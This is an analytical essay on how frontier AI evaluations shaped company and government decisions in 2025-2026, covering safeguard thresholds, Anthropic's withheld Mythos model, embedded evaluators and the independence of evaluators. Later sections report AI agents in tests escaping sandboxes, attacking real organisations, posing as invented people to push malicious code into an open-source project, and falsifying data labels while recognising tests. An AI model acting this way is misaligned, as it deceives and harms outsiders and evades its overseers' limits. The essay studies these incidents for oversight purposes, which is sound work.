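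On other tests the agent did about as well as o3, and *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* describes the two systems' dangerous capability results as similar overall. OpenAI had not classified o3 as High, so the scores can't fully explain why it classified the agent that way. The company said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice and was acting as a precaution. In August, it also classified the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High, in almost the same words. If OpenAI had not classified the agent as High in July, it would probably have introduced the safeguards three weeks later, with GPT-5.

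Once safeguards are in place, further results at the same threshold have less effect on what a developer does. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in 2026, it found it hard to be sure whether the model could significantly help someone make known weapons, but it applied its filters anyway. It also said it may analyse a threshold in less detail if it already has the protections required for models that cross it. In biology, the tests that could still change a decision are mainly those for the next threshold, which concerns new weapons.

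Government institutes have also found flaws that companies then fixed. OpenAI disclosed in September 2025 that the US center had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together could let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute had begun testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May, before the agent's launch, and sent more than a dozen reports that led to fixes. These are the best-documented cases of outside testers changing a product. But they were tests of safeguards and security, and OpenAI could fix the problems without giving up much.

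### The decision not to sell Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The model could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help, so the company limited it to a small number of partners, who would use it for defence. *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on the company's report, names only one earlier model that a developer at first withheld entirely from the public, OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. The commentary adds that OpenAI acted on a general worry about what its model might do, whereas Anthropic had specific findings.

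Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction, because its thresholds covered weapons, sabotage and automated research but not cyberattacks, and the company judged that catastrophic risks remained low. Anthropic therefore made the most far-reaching voluntary decision in the table in response to a result that no rule obliged it to act on. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes respond to its own tests to its own disadvantage, but not that frontier safety frameworks make companies do so.

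Outside tests supported Anthropic's description of the model. In the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges. No model had solved any challenge at that level before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended system.

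The institute published these results after Anthropic had announced the restriction. Government bodies had tested the model beforehand, and Anthropic says it considered outside results in its risk assessment, but it attributes the decision to its own testing. Outside results could plausibly have influenced the decision, but this is not documented. Without the cyber findings, Anthropic would very probably have sold the model widely, as it did its earlier ones. Other motives may have contributed, since alarming results also advertise a model, as Leicht pointed out.

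Anthropic loosened the restriction over the following months. It extended access to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with filters on dangerous requests, and reserved Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for trusted partners. By November, security teams and life scientists could apply for the latest version through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The evaluation result limited who could use the most dangerous abilities for much longer than it delayed public access to a model of this class.

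### A government order after an outside test

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became available, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using them, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, calls the order the first known US use of export control powers of this kind.

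The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company then tried the same problems on other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight models tested on the exploit, including Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration.

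Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. The commerce secretary found that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal.

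An outside test had therefore contributed to a government's decision to make a company withdraw two models, although the two sides disagree about how. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the order did not describe the security concern in detail and that officials had given only verbal evidence. According to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about the model. By the official's account, the reported weakness raised the concern, but Anthropic's reaction to it led to the controls.

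If Anthropic's comparison is right, the government also overreacted, because the technique that led to the withdrawal gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from older models. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but it named the models it compared. The technique was also much narrower than a general method for defeating Fable 5's safeguards, which the US government, the British institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had failed to find in thousands of hours of testing before release.

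Governments and developers had no agreed way to judge how serious such a finding was. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score each bypass on four criteria:

- how much ability it unlocks beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily other people could find it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. A scale like this might have prevented the withdrawal, or at least made the government explain it.

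Compulsion of this kind is rare, as the Belfer Center's count of government actions found.

### Weeks of delay

Less than two weeks after the order to Anthropic, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners approved by the government, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called it the first such request to an American company before a release. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and expected to stagger the launch, but not to need government approval for each customer. It released the model to about 20 companies on 26 June, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and set the public launch for 9 July, 13 days later.

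OpenAI's own results did not require this. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the strongest version was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. In tests on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, the model found bugs and some components of an attack, but it did not assemble a complete attack by itself. OpenAI accepted that a threshold can't cover every way people might use a model, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. But it objected to the government's procedure becoming normal practice, because the procedure kept the model from defenders as well as attackers.

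The delay is well documented, but it is unclear what part evaluation played in it. Officials cited security concerns and did not publish a result that explained the request. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI linked the limited launch to an executive order on testing new models, and the order's procedures did not yet exist. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration gave its approval after additional tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and meetings with OpenAI. A White House official replied that no approval was necessary or had been given.

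Companies have a strong reason to add safeguards instead of delaying a release. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter and narrowed it afterwards. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general access by "weeks or months". Users had more harmless requests refused, but the company could start selling the model sooner.

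The public waited nine weeks for a filtered Mythos-class model and 13 days for GPT-5.6, far less than the extra year Barnes had hoped for. These delays gave software makers some time to fix flaws, but they were too short for much new alignment research. Meanwhile, researchers inside the companies could keep working on more capable models.

### Has a result halted development?

Early signs from Mythos Preview's training worried Anthropic enough that it reviewed the model's alignment for 24 hours before making an early version widely available to staff on 24 February. In this review, the first of its kind at the company, Anthropic sought assurance that the model would not damage its internal systems. Though brief, the review was a precaution taken during development because of a model's expected abilities, as Shevlane and colleagues had recommended.

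OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a stronger rule, which required development to halt at the Critical level. But the company judged its safeguards for Astra sufficient for release on 1 September 2026, so any halt must have ended within weeks of its August announcement about the model.

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training in 2026 after incidents in which AI systems had misbehaved. That shows they can slow down, but the immediate reason was those incidents, not a score on a planned test. The public record could miss some cases, because a company that changed or abandoned a training run after a worrying result would have little reason to announce it, especially if its competitors might learn from the details. But nobody can count unannounced decisions as evidence that evaluation works.

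### Late reports and moving thresholds

Some companies have released models without first publishing their test results. Google publicly released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a report on the model and its tests, about three weeks later. The card included little detail about dangerous capabilities. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because it did not consider it a frontier model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 that July and published its model card about six weeks later.

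Because the reports came late, outsiders could not check the results or question the releases until people were already using the models. The delay doesn't prove that Google or xAI skipped or ignored the tests, since they might have had reassuring results that they hadn't written up. California's SB 53 has since made such late reporting illegal for large developers.

Anthropic published a long report on Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day it announced the model and the date it treated as deployment. Its policy requires it to explain how a significantly more capable model changes its assessment of the risks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that this duty arose before the announcement. If so, Anthropic broke its own rule, though this is a less serious failure than releasing a model to everyone without a report.

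Companies have also changed their rules when a model was about to test them. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the new protections had to meet, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working under pressure from a state. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* accused the company of weakening its promises just as a model triggered them. The change made it easier to comply in time, so activating the protections was less impressive than it would have been under the old standard.

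Anthropic's revision of February 2026 is harder to judge. It replaced the research threshold that the company was struggling to show its models had not crossed. One of the new thresholds, for sabotage by AI systems with extensive access, was lower in an important respect, since Anthropic believed that several of its past models would already meet it. A company trying only to escape its rules would not have set such a threshold. But the same revision removed most of Anthropic's promises to pause, so crossing a threshold had milder consequences for the company.

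Evaluators and developers learn more about a danger as models approach it, so some late changes are reasonable. A revision is more suspicious if it relaxes what the company must do about the model it is about to release. The May 2025 change did this, and Anthropic's July 2026 exemption for a steady overall rate of progress may have too, since it came four months before the company said it might soon cross the research threshold.

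### What governments relied on

Evaluation's clearest effect on American federal policy is the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, it gave three agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary process for working with developers, and the order bars any mandatory licence for releasing a model. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release.

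Mythos Preview probably helped to bring about the order, but the evidence is circumstantial. Trump signed it eight weeks after Anthropic announced the model. A nearly identical draft had leaked on 22 May (Pompilio, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, 2026), so officials had most of the text within seven weeks of the announcement. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government as officials developed the approach, starting about two weeks after the announcement. The administration also disliked regulation, and EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) lists reducing burdensome AI rules among the order's goals. Such an administration seems unlikely to have set up a testing process at that moment without some evidence that models had become dangerous. But officials could have had other reasons, including unpublished intelligence.

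Evaluation results formed part of the documented case for California's SB 53. The law's findings cite the work of an expert group that the governor had asked to advise on frontier AI. In its final report, published in June 2025, the group said that evidence of weapons risks had grown since its March draft, and it pointed to developers' own reports of sudden gains in capability.

Evaluation results probably did not decide whether California legislated. The legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, before Anthropic or OpenAI had activated their stronger safeguards, and the governor vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a bill from the same senator. New evidence may have helped persuade him, but SB 53 also required much less of companies, which would have made it easier to sign whatever the tests had found.

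European officials relied even less on particular results. Negotiators agreed on the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, when most of the published evidence came from small trials like those of GPT-4. Legislators in Europe and California also used training computation to define which models their laws cover, and a developer can calculate that before running any tests.

The American executive order instead uses the agencies' cyber tests to determine which models it covers. This makes results matter more, but it also makes a false low score more serious. If the agencies fail to draw out a model's full ability, they may leave it out of the process the order created for the most dangerous models.

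## How independent are the evaluators?

Outside evaluators had more freedom by late 2026 than in 2023, when ARC Evals tested GPT-4 under a non-disclosure agreement. Some can now publish their conclusions without a company's approval. But the companies still decide what the evaluators see and how much of the evidence others may read.

### What an evaluator needs from a developer

To find a danger in time, evaluators need access to the model while the company can still change its plans. They need a version without safeguards, because a refusal can hide an ability that an attacker would later unlock. They need to read the reasoning the model writes before it answers, which may show that it has recognised a test. They also need internal information from the company, because some dangers depend on things no test can measure, such as how well the company monitors its own AI agents. Finally, they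 need time to follow up odd results and the right to tell people outside the company what they found.

OpenAI says it has supported outside testing of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it reported giving outside testers early checkpoints of o3 (copies saved partway through training) and the final launch candidates.

Time has been scarcer. In September 2026, Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also wrote in 41–51% of samples that it might be in a test, so Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. With a few more weeks, Apollo might have been able to build tests that the model didn't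 recognise.

### Danger before release

Barnes has argued since 2023 that testing a finished model just before its release is too late. METR took the same position in a January 2025 post, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. By the time of such a test, the company's staff may have been using the model for weeks, as Anthropic's had with Mythos Preview, and an employee could already have misused it.

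According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), a misaligned model at this stage might, for example, start running copies of itself without permission or tamper with its successor's training. Apollo adds that the risk depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model. An evaluator who receives only the finished model can't check those procedures.

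The argument has less force for misuse by the public, which a test shortly before release can still prevent.

### Desks inside the companies

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make one hard to shut down.

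That report did not need the companies' approval, but METR disclosed other concessions. Any company could withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its private information. All four named companies stayed, but readers can't know whether a fifth took part and left. METR also admitted that it had contested few redactions and had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

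That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like" access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised something similar. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work on these terms. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six people, who have company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

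On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire works on interpretability. The table compares these arrangements with METR's work elsewhere.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators examine | What the company can hold back or delay | Length and exit |
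|---|---|---|---|
| METR with four companies, spring 2026 | Risks from AI agents inside the companies | Its own private information; one week's notice of the report | A one-month window; any company could leave silently |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Risks across the company, with employee-like access | Certain sensitive information, but not the whole report | Ongoing, while Anthropic allows it |
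| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control | Confidential information; OpenAI can request a delay | Four months |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Confidential information; OpenAI can request a delay | First of two planned assessments |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Confidential information and all results on internal-only models; OpenAI can request a delay | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for 2027 |
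| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Confidential information; OpenAI can request a delay | Continuing collaboration |

Most of this work examines what models tend to do and whether the company would notice, rather than what they can do. That fits the argument about internal use, but it means the deepest access given so far adds little to outside evidence on biological weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, but it gives evaluators other than METR less access and narrower rights to publish.

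Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any requests for more access, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. Transluce is not accepting payment. It says the pilot is "not comparable" to employee-level access.

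The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most, because the case against release testing is about those models. If Transluce found a serious fault in a model that OpenAI used but never released, it could tell the committee but not the public.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms with OpenAI, which rule out redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable and let Apollo explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported the same complaint from many safety researchers.

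Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing about the scope of their agreement. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training", according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect them doing so. If Meinke is right, OpenAI can prevent a finding without ending the agreement, by interpreting it narrowly.

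### What METR found at Anthropic

The most informative embedded assessment so far concerns the speed of Anthropic's own research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

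Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

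METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, that would mean other causes alone would have raised it to only about 1.2 times the old rate. The split matters because Anthropic's research threshold depends on whether automation is a plausible cause of the doubling. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI.

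Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outside readers can see how much the benchmark estimate varies with the method and compare it with public scores for released models, but they can't examine the private evidence that led most of the team to choose a figure near 2 instead of, say, 1.4.

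Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities. This was a more serious limit than a redaction, because METR can still take redacted evidence into account in its judgement.

The assessment still gave the public information that Anthropic had not. In its August Risk Report, the company said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version added "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An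 evaluator without access to the private version could not have shown that the public wording was more reassuring than the company's own view.

This is good evidence that METR can disagree with a company that controls its access, but weaker evidence that it could publish a finding that would badly hurt the company. Rapid progress was unlikely to embarrass a business about to list its shares.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked for the unredacted report. On 4 December White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused, saying that the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic's reason justifies not publishing the details, but it is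 a weaker reason for not showing them to a committee in private, unless the company doubts that the committee would keep them secret.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

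The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

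OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to judge which account is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if the person shared them with a safety organisation. But an employee who can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are allowed will probably say less, and the evaluator won't know what it missed. The rule that OpenAI must confirm staff remarks before Apollo publishes them may give employees some protection, since they know in advance how Apollo can use what they say. It also lets OpenAI prevent Apollo from publishing an awkward remark unless Apollo can establish the point independently.

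### Friends, funders and job offers

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The essay's best evidence is METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of these employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

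People also move between evaluators and developers. Barnes came to evaluation from OpenAI. During the acceleration study, one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague without the conflict to review that person's work. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thought Goodfire's assessment looked much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

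Evaluators' funders can also have ties to AI developers. In 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive at the time, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined Anthropic.

METR depends on AI developers for access and free use of their models, but not for money. It is funded by donations, and in August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. METR acknowledged in the acceleration study that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. This concern may make an evaluator gentler even if no one asks it to be.

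Defenders of these arrangements reply that few people know how to test a frontier model, and most of those who do have worked at the companies or know people there. Excluding them all would leave evaluators who were independent but easy to fool. This is a reasonable defence of shared staff, but it doesn't explain why companies restrict what evaluators see. One METR staff member has argued that companies' willingness to share access and information is a bigger bottleneck than METR's own capacity or expertise.

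### Auditors and bank examiners

Other regulated industries have similar conflicts. Bank examiners and accountants often go on to work in the businesses they once checked, and companies choose and pay their own auditors. American law imposes waiting periods on some of these moves. A senior bank examiner must wait a year before joining a bank they oversaw, and similar limits apply to auditors who want certain jobs at a former client. OpenAI's agreements likewise include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

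Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Embedded evaluators also work inside the company they oversee and have roughly similar access to information, but they don't have the same powers. Bank supervisors work for a public authority that can demand records and order a bank to change its practices, and the bank can't remove them. Even those powers don't guarantee a good result. The Federal Reserve's supervisors identified weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank well before it failed in 2023 but did not force the bank to fix them in time.

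Financial audit is a closer match, because the client picks the auditor. But the law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited, and standard-setters have settled what a financial auditor must examine. Illinois will require audits of frontier developers' safety practices from 2028. An American listed company that dismisses its auditor must also disclose the change and any recent disagreement over the accounts. Under the terms of METR's spring pilot, by contrast, an AI company could have withdrawn without the public learning that it had taken part.

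## Does evaluation speed up AI, cause accidents or displace other safety work?

Even an accurate test by an independent evaluator has drawbacks. In 2026, models attacked real organisations while being tested, and these accidents are well documented. There is less evidence that evaluation speeds up AI, and almost no quantitative evidence on whether it takes people and money away from better safety work.

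### Auto-GPT

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its safety report briefly described the ARC Evals tests, in which the model planned its own steps and gave commands to a computer. About two weeks later, Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a similar loop. The user entered a goal, and the program repeatedly prompted the model for an action, carried it out and fed the result back. Auto-GPT became very popular within weeks. Richards later told ARC Evals that the description of its tests had inspired him.

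ARC Evals replied that somebody would probably have built a similar program soon anyway. LangChain, a toolkit for connecting language models to other software, was developed independently before ARC Evals published its work. The reply is a good one, because the idea of letting a model use tools in a loop was already spreading. The description of the tests may have brought Auto-GPT forward by weeks or months, but it can't have made the underlying model more capable. Agents built on GPT-4 completed only the easiest of ARC Evals' twelve tasks that summer.

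ARC Evals still took the concern seriously enough to redact parts of its August 2023 paper. Redaction makes a test harder for other researchers to check or reuse, and it may not have protected much here, because Broadley quickly reproduced most of the work.

Evaluations can help developers more directly if developers train models on them, because a task that a computer can score can also be used for training. METR keeps most of its software tasks private, which limits this use but also makes the tasks harder for outsiders to inspect.

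### The chart that investors watch

METR's time-horizon chart, which plots the length of the tasks that successive models can complete, has a far larger audience than most safety research. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (February 2026) described a technology industry that awaited each update with excitement and unease. In January 2026, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia called the performance of AI agents on long tasks the "one exponential curve to bet on". They extrapolated from METR's seven-month doubling time and predicted that agents could reliably do a day of expert work by 2028 and a year of it by 2034. An article in *The Atlantic* used the chart as evidence that the AI boom was not a bubble.

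A researcher who wrote one of METR's tasks has since become less proud of the work, and argued in 2026 that publishing the chart probably increases existential risk. Part of the argument is that evidence of steady, rapid progress encourages AI companies, their investors and their suppliers to spend more. They profit when AI automates work, while everyone else bears much of the risk. This evidence is less useful to the public, because people who use AI every day already have a fair idea of what it can do.

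The critic also compares the chart with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Chipmakers came to treat this observation as a schedule, and each invested enough to keep up because it expected to fall behind its competitors otherwise. The critic thinks METR's trend line similarly helps cause the progress it records, even if no company trains on METR's tasks or tries to score well on them.

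One reader objected that the trend is older than the chart. METR published the chart in March 2025, and it showed a seven-month doubling across models already released since 2019, so it can't have influenced any of them. Growth has been faster since. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts it at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. This gives the critic little support, because the faster trend seems to start with models released in 2024, before anyone had seen the chart, and the post links it to the growing use of reinforcement learning.

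That weakens the critic's case but does not disprove it, because a trend can start for one reason and continue partly for another. The same reader also compared AI progress to the laws of physics, which do not depend on anyone's will. The comparison is unconvincing because people decide how much to spend on training, and the critic's claim is about that decision.

The size of the effect depends on whether the chart only attracts some extra money or also makes computing power grow faster. If developers' computing power grows fourfold a year and the chart led investors to fund a tenth more, developers would reach any given level about 25 days early (ln 1.1 / ln 4 = 0.069 years). If developers treated the chart as a schedule and this raised the growth rate itself by a tenth, from 4 times a year to 4.4, they would reach the level otherwise expected after three years about ten weeks early, and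 the gap would keep widening. These figures are invented, and a tenth is probably too high for either effect, since investors can also look at AI companies' revenue and try the products themselves.

The schedule theory has less support, though it would matter more if it were true. Chipmakers depended on suppliers who had to design new equipment years ahead, so a common timetable helped all of them. AI companies need one less, and they can see from their competitors' latest models how fast they must move. The critic believes that companies try to score higher on METR's chart and that this noticeably speeds up progress in the short run, but offers no evidence.

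The chart also helps people trying to prepare for AI. The critic concedes that it seems to inform governments, and Cotra used time horizons to see how quickly AI progress had overtaken her January 2026 forecasts. Several months' warning would justify speeding up AI by a few weeks if somebody used the warning to prepare, but the chart would have done harm if only investors acted on it.

METR can slightly influence how people read the chart, and in January 2026 it published a note by Thomas Kwa that answered common misinterpretations and explained the measure's limitations. Kinniment and colleagues warned in November that the abilities most relevant to automated AI research are becoming harder to measure, which may reduce the chart's influence.

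### Agents that left the exercise

In ARC Evals' 2023 experiments, a person approved every action an agent took in a web browser. Staff had instructions to stop a run if the agent was about to interact with anyone who had not agreed to take part. ARC Evals considered whether an agent might hide a harmful action from its supervisors, concluded that these agents weren't capable enough, and warned that this could change. By 2026, evaluators were running far more attempts than people could supervise step by step.

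On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. They found that agents in a cyber evaluation had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute had run the evaluation 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

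In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It posed as several invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. The agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases the agents failed only because a person was paying attention.

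AISI had given the agents open internet access, as a real attacker would have, so they did not have to break out of anything. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that the exercise had no solution within its intended limits. But agents sometimes went beyond the limits even when they had everything they needed, so the mistake only partly explains their behaviour. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that their actions were real. The incident is therefore good evidence that a capable agent may deceive strangers to finish a task, but weaker evidence that it would do so knowing that the strangers were real.

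The institute ended the runs within an hour of the alert and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations for about two months. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by the time of the paper's publication on 1 October the institute had tightened its internet access controls, started monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reassessed how it designed them. It could then resume most of its testing.

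Two companies had disclosed similar incidents in the two weeks before AISI's report. On 21 July OpenAI announced that models it was testing had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape a sealed environment. They then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In August OpenAI published a 37-page account of the attack, and METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

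OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. In six runs, the earliest from April, Claude models had reached the internet and gained access to the systems of a total of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models reached several hundred rows of one organisation's data, and that 15 real systems ran harmful software that a model had put online. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment. An older model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest one stopped.

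Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, whereas AISI's rate was about one in 12. The comparison is rough because the models and exercises differed, but a gap this large suggests that the risk depends heavily on how the test is designed, especially on whether agents have open internet access.

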